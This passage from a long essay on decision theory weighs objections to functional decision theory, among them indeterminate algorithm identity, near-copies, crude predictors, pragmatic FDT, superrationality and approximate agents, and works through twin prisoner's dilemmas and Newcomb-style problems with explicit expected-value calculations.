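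Anyone who sees 7336 on the ordinary calculator can predict that the foreign one will show –7336 without doing the addition, whether the foreigners regard that answer as positive or negative. If she supposes that the sum had come to 7337, she will expect –7337 on the foreign display under either reading. But she cannot infer the tea's temperature from the sum, and anyone who wanted the tea to display the answer would have to do the addition first to choose the labels.

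The commenter admitted that this test only works for programs that take enough effort to run for the shortcut to be noticeable. But they thought this was good enough for an agent looking for copies of herself, since she doesn't know her own output while she is still deciding.

A critic might object that mere correlations are informative too. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, learning that someone smokes helps one guess whether she has the lesion. A longer comment on the essay avoids this objection by using proof instead of statistics. In its example, a program written in C plays a prisoner's dilemma from a red room. Its twin, in a blue room, is the same program written in a made-up language that differs from C only in swapping capital and small letters. The first program assumes that it will cooperate. It can prove that exchanging "red" and "blue" throughout its reasoning leaves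 every step valid, and that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, so the twin must cooperate too. It can prove in the same way that if it defects, the twin defects. It therefore cooperates, because mutual cooperation is better for it than mutual defection.

No such proof connects a smoker's decision with her lesion. The proof is a good answer to the claim that notation makes everything indeterminate, because it allows for a difference in notation and still reaches a definite result. But it depends on already knowing that the twin runs a translation of the same program.

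Another defender denies that the calculators compute the same function, arguing that what a calculator computes cannot depend on how people read its display, since they can read it in different ways. The ordinary machine turns 2 + 2 into 4, and the foreign one turns it into –4. But the foreign machine has to work out the ordinary sum before it adds the minus sign, so both displays depend on a smaller function that the machines share. A reader asked why the ordinary machine couldn't equally work out –4 and then drop the sign.

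These defenders disagree about whether the two functions are the same, but they agree on how the displays vary together. This considerably weakens MacAskill's argument. He argues that because which algorithm a machine runs depends on interpretation, how the agent should act does too. That follows only if different interpretations imply different dependencies, and in his calculator example they don't. The same is true of a predictor who simulates the agent. If she read her simulation's answers the wrong way round, she would fill the boxes wrongly and would not be right 99 per cent of the time.

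### Near-copies and a paradox about twins

Bentham's Bulldog also asks a harder question. If an agent chose differently, would a similar but not identical counterpart also choose differently? The essay's examples are a brother, an almost exact copy, and two successive versions of the AI model Claude. According to the essay, functional decision theory gives no answer whenever the predictor is not running an exact simulation of the agent.

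One way to answer is to ask what the agent would expect if she learned her own output. The essay rejects this method because it brings back the correlations that the theory ignores. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to take two boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. An agent who learned that she would take one box would expect to lack the gene and to find the million. The method would therefore tell her to take one box, but the functional theorist wants her to take both.

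The defender might try to repair the method by counting only what an agent learns about other algorithms. The essay then changes the smoking lesion case so that an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision is now evidence about another algorithm's output, but that evidence still shouldn't stop her from smoking. The defender therefore needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on how often two agents' choices agree and that disregards irrelevant likenesses, such as telling similar jokes. The essay expresses doubt that any such measure exists.

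The essay is persuasive about near-copies, but it goes too far in claiming that the theory gives no advice in any actual case or standard thought experiment. The standard thought experiment involves exact copies, and the red-room proof connects two programs without using statistics. Nobody has offered a comparable proof for near-copies such as a brother or a later model.

One commenter asked whether there was any decision problem the theory's supporters could not answer, and thought the difficulty was usually one of estimation. A voter might know that she should vote if her decision has an influence of at least 0.02 on similar voters, but not know how large her influence is. This reply is incomplete, because an evidential theorist could use a rule of the same form. Before the voter can estimate her influence, she has to know whether the figure measures how often the voters' choices agree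 or how far those choices depend on a shared function.

The essay also describes a paradox. An agent faces someone who was psychologically identical to her until the dilemma began, and that person defects. Since the other player has defected, the agent should defect too. But then the two are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect. The essay anticipates the objection that two players cannot run the same algorithm if one bases her choice on the other's, so it stipulates that the agent does not do this and considers only what she has most reason to do.

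The loop arises because each act the agent considers changes whether she has a twin. A functional agent avoids it because her graph stays fixed while she compares her options. Whether or not the graph has an arrow to the other player's choice, it gives her a stable answer, so the paradox is less damaging than the essay suggests.

### Could part of the economy be running one's algorithm?

MacAskill expected defenders to look for a better account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm. He thinks that under most such accounts, too many processes would count as running the same one. Suppose a process underlying some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, all instantiations of a function vary together in the scenarios a functional agent imagines. When she imagines her function returning "two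 boxes" instead of "one box", she would therefore also have to imagine a different economy. The change might be worth far more than a million dollars, although it plainly has nothing to do with her choice.

Abram Demski, a researcher who defends this family of theories, agreed in his comments on the critique that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account, and said that a successful account should not have this consequence. Others consider the problem less serious. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply from July 2026, counts a match as relevant only if the agent can find it and gain by acting on it.

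On the blog, a commenter argued that Chalmers's stricter standard already removes the problem, because it would require the economy to contain something close to a full simulation of a human brain. If the economy somehow did, the commenter accepted that a person's decision could slightly alter its workings without causing the change. Bentham's Bulldog could not see how defecting would make any difference to such a system.

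The commenter's reply works for complicated agents. A process that paralleled a person's thoughts for an afternoon would be in the same position as the tea. To implement her decision function, it would have to respond as she would to everything she might have seen or been told, and nobody has given a reason to expect a market to do that by accident.

Simple functions are different because unrelated systems can share them. An agent might cooperate if the reward for mutual cooperation is above a certain figure and otherwise defect. A thermostat that switches off above a certain temperature has the same structure, and so does a company that reorders stock when its supply falls below a certain level. Both match the agent's response to every input if we may relabel dollars as degrees or as boxes in a warehouse. The agent has to limit which relabellings count in order to keep thermostats out of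 her graph, but neither Chalmers's requirement nor the formula for functional decision theory specifies that limit.

### Choosing a level of description

Demski gave another reason to think that there is a fact about which computations occur. Anyone who explains consciousness or suffering in terms of computation already needs such a fact, whatever they think about Newcomb's problem. He doubts that MacAskill can reject it without giving up that approach to the mind. This would be a problem for some sceptics, but needing the fact for a theory of mind as well as for decision theory doesn't show that it exists. Schweizer denies that computation is intrinsic to physical systems but still thinks that a version of the computational theory of mind is defensible.

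Demski also suggested that an agent's suppositions about her own function might be subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are. He conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. An agent who adopted his suggestion could use the theory even if there were no objective fact about whether two agents run the same algorithm, but she could not claim to have discovered that someone was her twin.

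Schweizer's own comparison of computation to tables allows for discovery even if computation depends on an observer. He says that whether an object is a table depends on human practices rather than on its microscopic structure, but that given those practices, an object may or may not meet the criteria. The same applies to the calculators. If we treat the keys as inputs and the displays as outputs, and pair each number with the same number under the opposite sign, then whether the two machines match on every sum is a question of fact. Someone could believe that they match and find out otherwise by trying a few more sums.

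A decision problem also supplies much of the description that a physical object alone lacks. If the output wire of the circuit described above opens a door marked "cooperate" when its voltage is high, the other player needs to know when the door opens, not whether the circuit computes "or" or "and". In the twin dilemma, the relevant outputs are the acts that determine who receives the money, and changing the notation does not change the payments. MacAskill allows that very major work might produce a version of the theory that overcomes this objection, though he thinks other faults would remain.

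The payoffs don't settle everything, however. Suppose two players use the same routine for weighing rewards, but each then applies a check of their own that can overrule it. The agent's check looks for signs of fraud, and her counterpart's looks for insults. In this dilemma neither check finds anything, so both players do whatever the shared routine recommends. Their complete decision functions still differ, because they would react differently to an insult. If the players must share a complete function, there is no arrow between them and the agent should defect. If sharing the routine is enough, an arrow runs from the routine to both choices and she should cooperate.

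Both descriptions are accurate, and the agent could know every step of both procedures without learning which description to use. If a shared part were always enough, almost everyone would count as a twin, since most agents have some routine in common, such as comparing two amounts of money. Requiring the complete function to match would rule out nearly every counterpart except an exact copy. MacAskill's objection still applies to the cases in between, including the "close approximation" that Levinstein and Soares had in mind when describing the twin.

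## The pragmatic view: use whatever equivalence can be shown

In July 2026, a decision theorist writing on the Alignment Forum replied to the sceptics by proposing pragmatic functional decision theory (pragmatic FDT), which gives up trying to define when two algorithms are the same. The theorist agrees with critics that the original theory relies on an undefined notion of algorithmic identity, but thinks this is a fault in the formulation and not in the underlying idea.

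### The four steps

An agent who follows the proposal first works out what causal decision theory recommends and how much she can expect from following it, which gives her a baseline. She then searches the world for processes that are probably isomorphic to her own decision process. For each process, she supposes that it will follow the rule corresponding to whatever rule she adopts for turning inputs into outputs, and she looks for the rule with the best results. She weights those results by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as the causal baseline describes. She adopts the best rule she finds if it beats the baseline, and otherwise takes the act that causal decision theory recommends.

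In this proposal, an isomorphism is a reversible relabelling. Let f be the agent's function, g the counterpart's, and φ a reversible relabelling that pairs each input of f with an input of g, and each output of f with an output of g. The functions are isomorphic if g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹. This means that translating any input of g into f's terms, applying f, and translating the output back always gives g's output. If the counterpart reads the rules and answers in French, φ translates between French and the agent's language. For MacAskill's two calculators, φ adds or removes a minus sign, and the agent doesn't have to decide what the sign means.

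The relabelling doesn't have to cover everything. Two calculators can match on addition even if one has a key that the other lacks. When the agent faces an exact copy, each of her thoughts corresponds to one of the copy's, but she only needs to know that both players will cooperate or both will defect. This helps with the two players who share a routine for weighing rewards but have different checks, one for fraud and one for insults. Nothing in their dilemma triggers either check, so their functions match on every input that could arise in it, and the agent can cooperate without deciding whether they have "the same" function overall.

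Partial matches can also be too easy to find. If the agent checks only a single input, any two players who both cooperate on that input match, just as the cooling tea matched one run of the machine.

Requiring her to gain from a match rules out many unwanted matches, including the one with the thermostat whose threshold parallels hers, because the thermostat doesn't decide who gets the money. But the fact that she would gain from a match doesn't show that it is real. If the thermostat heats her own house and she wants the house warmer, she would gain if changing her rule about rewards also changed the thermostat's setting, but it wouldn't.

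The author does give a test for a similar case, in which a predictor looks for a gene that goes with taking both boxes. We would accept a match between the gene and the decision only if we saw the gene change with the agent's decision. Taken strictly, this test is too demanding, because tampering with one twin's brain wouldn't change the other twin's choice either. A better test is to change the problem and see how both processes respond. If the transparent box holds $2 million instead, the agent will take both boxes. A predictor who simulates her will predict this, while one who reads her genes will make the same prediction as before. The thermostat also fails this test, because changing the prizes doesn't affect it. But almost anyone would take both boxes with $2 million in the transparent one, so the agent also needs to try changes that she would respond to differently from other people.

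### Ways of finding a match

The author lists the tools for the search roughly in order of increasing effort and decreasing certainty, and regards them all as ordinary ways of judging whether two processes compute the same function.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or near-identity | An exact copy, or a faithful simulation of the agent | The copy may be less exact than it seems |
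| Same code on different machines | One program on two computers | Faulty hardware, timing, numbers too large for one machine |
| Different code for the same task | Two chess engines that always pick the same move | A position where they would differ |
| Similar behaviour in one kind of situation | Two negotiators from one culture who receive a low offer | The dilemma may fall outside that kind of situation |
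| Black-box testing | Trying many inputs and hunting for one that separates the processes | The input nobody tried |
| Checking a claimed predictor | Examining her record and running randomised trials | Her success may come from a gene or some other surface clue |

Randomised trials help because they can break the link between a person's choice and her genes. If experimenters vary the prizes at random, people will choose differently for reasons unrelated to ancestry, and a predictor who relies on ancestry will start making mistakes.

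This list is sensible, but its most reliable entries assume the hardest part. An agent can easily conclude that a known copy will choose as it does, but finding out that the person in the other room is a copy may be very difficult. The author also groups near-copies with exact copies as cases that barely need checking, although critics of functional decision theory think the theory gives the least guidance about near-copies. A small difference between two agents can have no effect on their choices in many dilemmas and still lead them to choose differently in another.

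### How sure the agent has to be

In the twin dilemma from Yudkowsky and Soares, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared function justifies cooperating if the counterpart otherwise chooses independently. The calculation changes if the counterpart might also choose the opposite of whatever the agent chooses. Let p be her credence that a shared function makes their choices match, and n her credence that he chooses the opposite. Otherwise, he chooses independently and cooperates with probability q.

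| How the counterpart chooses | Credence | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the agent | p | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Opposite to the agent | n | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Independently | 1 − p − n | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |

Multiplying each value by its credence and subtracting the total for defecting from the total for cooperating gives

999,000p − 1,001,000n − 1,000(1 − p − n) = 1,000,000(p − n) − 1,000.

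She should cooperate when this is positive, that is, when p − n exceeds 0.001. The independent counterpart's chance of cooperating doesn't affect the result, because defecting against him earns her an extra $1,000 whatever he does.

Less lopsided payoffs demand much more confidence. Suppose a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Set n to zero for now. Cooperating is then worth 3p + 3q(1 − p), and defecting is worth p + (1 + 4q)(1 − p). Cooperating gains 2 if the counterpart shares her function and costs 1 + q on average if he doesn't, so it wins when

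p > (1 + q)/(3 + q).

If independent counterparts always defect, she needs p to be above one third. If they cooperate half the time, the threshold is about 43 per cent, and if they always cooperate, it is one half. The threshold rises with q because defecting against a cooperator gains her 2 (5 instead of 3), while defecting against a defector gains her only 1.

These calculations use the same probabilities for both acts, but the four steps, read literally, compare the weighted value of cooperating with the value a causal theorist would put on defecting. With the smaller payoffs and q at one half, a causal theorist values defecting at 3, the same as the payoff from mutual cooperation. The agent would then see no gain in cooperating even with someone she knew to be her twin. This can't be the intended reading, since pragmatic agents are supposed to cooperate with their copies. The value of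 defecting has to include the chance that the other agent is a twin, who would defect if she did.

### Counterparts who do the opposite

A counterpart who always does the opposite of what the agent does still satisfies the definition of an isomorphism, because the relabelling can swap "cooperate" and "defect". One example is a twin that runs an identical program but has its output connected to the wrong buttons. Every step of its reasoning matches the agent's, yet she should defect against it. The agent therefore needs to know which of her acts corresponds to which of the counterpart's, as well as that the two processes are isomorphic.

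Reversed ties already occur in the standard treatment of Newcomb's problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, a predictor who errs predicts the opposite of what the agent's function returns. She is 99 per cent accurate, so p is 0.99 and n is 0.01. The difference of 0.98 is far above the 0.001 the agent needs. At the break-even accuracy of 50.05 per cent, p is 0.5005 and n is 0.4995, a difference of exactly 0.001.

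A small n hardly matters when p is large, but it matters a great deal when the payoffs make even a tiny p enough to act on. In the million-dollar dilemma, raising n from zero to 1 per cent raises the p the agent needs elevenfold, from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and q at one half, the same change raises the threshold only from about 42.9 to 43.9 per cent.

So the agent can't conclude that she should cooperate with every stranger just because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared function is enough and nobody could rule out such a chance. She may not be able to rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reversed tie either. She has some reason to expect p to be larger, because two people who understand the rules and want the money may reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, and nothing comparable would lead them to opposite conclusions. But her choice would still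 rest on a small difference between two guesses. Evidence of how the counterpart's acts correlate with hers is far more useful here than the bare possibility that they share a function.

### Predictors who use nationality or habit

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that a predictor can succeed without running anything like the agent's algorithm, since a Newcomb problem requires only that she do better than chance. She might know how the agent has behaved before, or where the agent comes from, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might also paint the transparent box green, the agent's favourite colour, so that the agent will struggle to leave it behind.

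On the most natural reading, a functional theorist treats all of these as mere correlations and takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, the theory recommends taking both boxes in most versions of the problem, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a reason to adopt the theory. A defender could insist that the prediction does depend on the agent's function, but MacAskill replies that nobody can tell whether it does without an account of this dependence.

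Most defenders who answered him accept that the agent should take both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality. A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* suggested asking whether the predictor relies on features that the agent can control through her choice. Taking only one box does not change her nationality. Another commenter pointed out that if the predictor never fills the box for the English, an Englishman has no chance of the million whatever he does, so perhaps even an evidential theorist should take both.

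That last reply also applies to predictors that use other facts, such as the agent's favourite colour, which she presumably knows as well as her nationality. Once she knows which fact the predictor used, and knows that fact about herself, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice. MacAskill's crude predictors are a challenge mainly when the agent doesn't know how they work, and then she has to divide her credence between the possible methods.

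In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski shared the feeling that the theory takes both boxes more often than one would like. He proposed separating Newcomb problems that matter to an evidential theorist from those that matter to a functional one, so that the theory need not take one box in every Newcomb problem. He also thought that even a prediction based on nationality might depend weakly on the agent's choice. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and it is part of the reason a Scottish agent chooses as she does. When she imagines choosing differently, she may have to imagine the other Scots who grew up with the tale choosing differently too. That would shift the national pattern the predictor relies on, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

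Habit is a harder case than nationality, because the agent's past choices also came from her decision function. If she faced the same problem last year and took one box, a predictor who looks up the record is using an output of that function. But she now has another year of memories, so the function has a different input and could return a different answer. The prediction depends on this year's decision only to the extent that the same factors determine her answer in both years. She would need a value for p, which she can't get by labeling the case "same algorithm" or "mere correlation".

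Pragmatic FDT takes the same position on nationality, and adds that Scots who see how the predictor works can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, as long as the predictor keeps relying on the old pattern. It also says that the agent should usually take both boxes against a shrewd person whose instinct for people is good but limited. This advice is hard to reconcile with weighting by probability. Suppose the shrewd observer really follows the agent's reasoning one time in five and otherwise guesses independently. Then p is 0.2, and with the usual prizes, taking one box is worth $199,000 more than taking both. The advice makes sense if the observer is responding to something else, such as a sincere manner that the agent can keep up while planning to take both boxes.

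### Does the advice jump?

MacAskill's other objection begins with a physical process, S, which works like the smoking lesion. It inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. Functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose S affects the box through a person, who examines S, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. A functional theorist would presumably call this a prediction and take one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that adding a person should matter so much. The person might only partly understand what she is doing, or not understand it at all, and at some level of understanding the advice would have to switch. In his second version, no person is added, and S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor.

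The MIRI employee denied that adding a person changes anything. In the simplest graph of the case, S comes before the agent's decision whether or not anyone looks at S, so the agent takes both boxes in either case. This seems right if S only makes one choice more likely. If S contained the agent's whole decision procedure, someone who examined S could work out what the agent's function returns and would be a predictor in the full sense.

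The defenders mostly replied to the version in which S grows more complicated by saying that good advice often changes abruptly. A traveller comparing two hotels may switch from one to the other because of a one-cent change in price. Demski noted that the advice of causal decision theory can also change abruptly. If a coin toss decides which of two causal structures the agent is in, a slight change in the coin's bias can change what she should do. Another commenter imagined raising the probability that the agent faces the smoking lesion rather than Newcomb's problem. At some probability, taking both boxes becomes better than taking one.

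This answer works for an agent who is unsure about the process, and the hotel is a fair comparison. With the usual prizes and n at zero, taking both boxes is better by $100 when p is 0.0009, and taking one box is better by $100 when p is 0.0011. The advice switches where the two acts are worth almost the same, so the small change in p has no important consequences.

But an agent could also face MacAskill's sequence knowing every physical detail of S at every stage. If a process either depends on her function or doesn't, her p should be 0 up to some stage and 1 at the next. Taking one box then goes from being worth $1,000 less than taking both to $999,000 more. Hotel prices don't jump like this. She could say she doesn't know at which stage the dependence begins, and let p rise smoothly along the sequence. Her advice would then change gradually, but she would still believe that the dependence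 begins suddenly at some stage.

The jump disappears only if dependence itself comes in degrees. It can easily do so if the process is a mixture. For example, a predictor might simulate the agent on a randomly chosen three days in ten and read her genes on the rest. Then p is 0.3 for an agent who knows everything about the predictor except which kind of day it is. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to mean graded dependence when they write that an imperfect model leaves the dependence "weakened, but not eliminated". Yet in their worked example the prediction depends fully on the agent's function, and a separate variable adds the occasional error. This represents a good model that sometimes fails, rather than a process that is only partly a model.

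One could score such processes by changing the situation in many ways and counting how often the process follows a change in the agent's decision. The gene would score zero, a perfect simulation would score 100 per cent, and a rough psychological sketch would fall in between. The score could rise gradually as S became more sophisticated. But the score is an average over many situations, and the agent is in only one. A sketch that follows her in 60 cases out of 100 may follow her perfectly in this one or not at all. If she can't tell which, she can use 0.6 as her p. An agent who knew every detail could tell, however, so the jump would return for her.

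Nobody will ever be that well informed about a predictor, so the jump does little harm to the theory as practical advice. It is more awkward for anyone who thinks the theory describes what makes a choice rational. The proposal for pragmatic FDT accepts such jumps and predicts several, each at a point where a usable match appears or changes. An agent clever enough to tell whether she is inside the predictor's simulation would even switch back, taking one box in the simulation and both in reality, and would collect $1,001,000.

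### What the pragmatic agent misses

The author admits that the search will often find nothing, and that the agent will then do what causal decision theory recommends. Two real twins who can't establish that they are twins may both defect and leave with $1,000 each. The author doesn't count this as a failure of the theory, because a true and useful match may be beyond an agent's ability to find. An agent who assumed she could always find one could run into contradictions. For instance, there might be a match that exists if and only if she fails to find it. A predictor could also defeat her by rewarding her for choosing her second-best option.

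How often she falls back on causal advice depends on what counts as finding a match. The author tells her to search for matches that are likely to be real, but also to weight each by its probability. These instructions can conflict in the million-dollar dilemma. A match with a 30 per cent chance of being real isn't likely, but acting on it has an expected gain of $299,000 if there is no chance of a reversed tie. An agent who ignored it as unproven would give up most of the benefit the theory was designed to provide.

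The author also accepts as legitimate that agents who differ in their ability to find matches will decide differently. A weak searcher facing a predictor harms only herself, but in a prisoner's dilemma the better searcher can be the one who loses. Suppose an agent discovers that her counterpart weighs payoffs exactly as she does, infers that their choices are linked, and cooperates. Her counterpart is worse at searching, so he finds no match, follows causal decision theory instead, and defects. She gets nothing and he gets $1,001,000. The match she found was false, because the search is part of the procedure that produces each player's choice, and their searches differed. Before she cooperates, she has to learn both how he weighs payoffs and whether he can learn the same about her.

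## The evidential and causal views: sameness of algorithm is not what matters

An evidential agent can cooperate without knowing whether her counterpart runs her algorithm, and the answer makes no difference to a causal agent's choice. The evidential agent uses two probabilities: a, the chance that her counterpart cooperates given that she does, and b, the chance that he cooperates given that she defects. In the million-dollar twin dilemma, cooperating is worth 1,000,000a dollars to her and defecting is worth 1,000,000b + 1,000, so she cooperates when a − b is above 0.001. A high value of a isn't enough, because a stranger might cooperate nine times in ten whatever she does. Then a and b are both 0.9, and she should defect.

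### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that this gap can be large between people who never communicate. He called the idea superrationality and tried it in a game with his friends and colleagues. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply with C or D. Replying C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while replying D gives the person who chose it $5. Each person cares only about her own bank balance. The letter explains that Hofstadter chose them all for their skill in reasoning about strange problems like this one.

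Each participant receives $38 if everyone replies C and $5 if everyone replies D. A lone defector receives $43, and replying D earns a participant $5 more than replying C, whatever the others do. Hofstadter argues that participants must work out their reply by reasoning and have nothing to choose, just as schoolchildren don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is. All twenty will reach whatever answer good reasoning leads to. The only possible results are therefore $38 each or $5 each, so a participant who sees this replies C.

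A causal theorist can accept that all good reasoners reach the same answer and still think that the answer is D. Common rationality supports C only for someone who treats the question as open while she deliberates and takes her own conclusion as evidence about everyone else's. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, partly because there is seldom an authority to vouch for everyone's rationality. Suppose the other players are near-copies of the agent. One has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the letter in a different font. These differences don't affect how they reason about the game, so their replies should still agree with hers.

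She doesn't need near-copies, though. C is worth 38a to her and D is worth 38b + 5, so she should reply C if a − b exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. She must therefore expect over 2.5 more Cs among the other 19 if she replies C than if she replies D.

A record of past games may not show her whether the gap is that large. Oesterheld points out that correlation between decisions makes sense here only as a matter of belief. If two similar agents both cooperate in a hundred games, the data contain no correlation, because neither agent's choice ever varied. She has to base her estimate largely on what she knows about how the others think, for example from how the organiser selected them.

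Other information can remove the gap. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a participant takes her postcard marked C to the post office. A postal worker who has read years of replies and predicts them almost perfectly tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. If she believes him, she expects one other cooperator whichever card she sends, so she switches to D and gets $7 instead of $2. The other players hear similar forecasts and reason in the same way, which is why most of them defect. She would also have switched if he had told her that all the others would cooperate, since D would then pay $43 and C $38.

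Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". An evidential agent can learn too much about her counterpart, because reliable evidence about what he will do closes the gap, while evidence about how he thinks improves her estimate of it.

### Agents too far away to observe

Oesterheld thinks people on Earth usually know too much about each other for superrationality to matter. Even if he received Hofstadter's letter, he would not infer the others' choices from his own with near certainty. He instead applies the argument to agents so distant that they cannot affect each other, in a universe or multiverse large enough to contain some who reason as we do.

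Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world with little of it left. She can advance her own aim by 1 unit, or advance other agents' aims by 100 by creating things they value, such as art and science. Far away, someone who cares about art might live in a world that is full of art but also has a lot of suffering she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, one's generosity is evidence of the other's, although neither will ever see the result. The EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives the idea its current name.

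When there are many agents, even a weak correlation can favour cooperation. With a million other players in the donation game instead of 19, C is the better reply once a − b exceeds 0.00025 per cent. But if the correlation were equally strong and negative, C would be the worse reply, and no observation of distant agents could show which correlation holds. Oesterheld assumes for most of his paper that more cooperation by one agent goes with more by the others. This assumption is plausible, but the case for C depends heavily on it.

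The agent has to estimate how common her way of reasoning is and what the agents who share it want, but she doesn't have to pick out any particular counterpart. Oesterheld claims to offer only weak evidence about what those agents want. He argues that the agent should help even those who can never help her, because others who can help her may be reasoning in the same way about her. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research lists work up to 2025, including a piece on when an evidential agent would look for evidence about correlations.

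### A counterpart with a different algorithm

*notes on can you control the past* contains comments that Soares sent Joe Carlsmith on an essay about decision theory. In the discussion, a reader described a case that is hard for the functional view. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who follows "AlienDT". She knows that AlienDT is a completely different algorithm from hers, but that it gives the same output as hers in this problem with probability 0.9. The reader thought she should definitely cooperate, and could not see how a functional theorist would reach that conclusion.

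If the 90 per cent holds whichever act she chooses, the evidential agent should cooperate. With the million-dollar payoffs, cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000. But an overall match rate of 90 per cent doesn't guarantee the same rate for each act. Two strangers who each independently cooperate 95 per cent of the time will match in 90.5 per cent of their games. If she and the alien are like those strangers, a and b are both 0.95, and she should defect. So even an evidential agent has to ask whether the alien would probably defect if she did.

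One commenter replied that agreement across most problems is almost no evidence of agreement on this one. If the agent learned that the figure applied to her present situation, and that the alien had the same inputs, she would have reason to cooperate. Another commenter had suggested the name "functional" over "algorithmic" decision theory for this sort of reason. In their example, Alice and an alien called Bob swap source code. If Alice can verify that Bob, given her code, will do whatever she does, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so she cooperates. The details of Bob's algorithm don't matter once she knows how he would respond to each of her choices. The commenter added that she could be confident of his responses for some other reason, without seeing the code.

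The reader asked what kind of dependence this was, since the two algorithms merely happened to be correlated. Every decision theorist asks how Bob would behave if Alice cooperated, and the dispute is about what that question means.

The reader's argument seems stronger in this exchange. The functional reply works when two different algorithms compute exactly the same function. It also works for Bob, whose choice depends on Alice's because he reads her code. AlienDT need not meet either condition. A functional agent's choice should depend on where the 90 per cent comes from. If the alien's procedure computes her function 80 per cent of the time and tosses a fair coin otherwise, their choices match 90 per cent of the time, and she cooperates. If instead radiation from a nearby star nudges both players towards cooperating on some days and defecting on others, no shared function links their choices.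 She then defects, while an evidential agent who can't measure the radiation cooperates. It is less obvious that the agent should "definitely" cooperate in this last case, which looks a lot like the smoking lesion.

### Two approximations of one theory

The problem may also affect two sincere followers of the same theory. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a 2022 LessWrong post, argues this for updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory, and applies the argument to both. A real agent cannot carry out the ideal theory's calculations in full. It might sample some of the possible outcomes and use rules of thumb for the rest. Another agent with a different design or more computing power would take different shortcuts, so strictly speaking the two compute different functions.

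In a graph of the case, each approximation therefore has its own node, with an arrow to it from the ideal theory. Suppose that each approximation gives the ideal answer 90 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the agent thinks the ideal answer is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect". The two outputs then match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

| How the agent evaluates her options | Chance that the other cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
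|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the output of her own approximation | 50 per cent either way | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Treats her output as evidence | 82 per cent if she cooperates, 18 per cent if she defects | $820,000 | $181,000 |

The post concludes that anyone who wants such a theory to cooperate with similar opponents should prefer a version that conditions on its own output. It doesn't claim that this version is better by some neutral standard. The post also criticizes the near-copy example in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, saying that the paper doesn't explain why an approximation would be enough.

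The evidential version has its own weakness, because the correlation depends on the agent not knowing the ideal answer. Once she is sure that the ideal answer is "cooperate", she expects the other player to cooperate 90 per cent of the time whatever she does, so defecting has an expected value of $901,000 and cooperating $900,000. The post allows for this by requiring that nothing she knows removes the correlation. But this condition is awkward, because the better she understands the theory both players are aiming at, the less reason she has to cooperate.

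A functional theorist might answer that the two agents could be using the same approximation. The post replies that the probability of this is too low, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory, perhaps infinitely many. But it gives no estimate, and in the million-dollar dilemma one in a thousand would be high enough. The reply also fails for two copies of one program.

The agents might also follow the ideal theory exactly in easy problems and approximate it only in hard ones. According to the post, they would then have to draw the line between easy and hard in the same place, because each node stands for a whole table of situations and outputs, and one different entry makes a different table. This seems too strict, because Yudkowsky and Soares give the output for each observation its own variable, so agents who disagree about some remote situation could still share the variable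 for their current one. But that variable's name also includes the agent's probabilities and her graph. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* also notes that the supposition covers only agents with her precise priors, graph and history of observations. Taken literally, this means that a twin with slightly different beliefs about the weather has a different variable.

A commenter on the 2022 post objected that the post takes the rules for such nodes too seriously, because the nodes are practical devices that different agents may draw differently. On this view, a functional agent can use one node for two similar approximations, but she still has to decide how similar they must be.

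### What the evidential agent pays

Correlations are easier to find than shared functions, and an agent who acts on every correlation can lose money. The standard example is the termite letter, known as XOR blackmail because exactly one of its two conditions must hold. The evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that her house has no termites, while causal and functional agents refuse. If one house in ten has termites, agents who pay have infestations as often as agents who refuse, but they also lose $1,000 in the nine cases out of ten without termites.

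The usual defence of evidential decision theory against such charges is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. It holds that the unwanted correlation disappears for an agent who knows her own motives. In an example with 200 people, 100 have the smoking lesion and feel a craving to smoke. Ninety of those with the craving smoke, and so do ten of those without it. With the cancer rates from the original problem, 89.2 per cent of smokers get cancer and 10.8 per cent of non-smokers do. But among people who feel the craving, the rate is 99 per cent whether they smoke or not, and among the rest it is 1 per cent either way. The craving *screens off* the act from the cancer, so once the agent knows whether she feels it, smoking is no further evidence about whether she will get cancer.

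The defence doesn't help with the letter, because the link between paying and a sound house comes from the predictor's honesty and accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential agent pays even if she already expects to pay.

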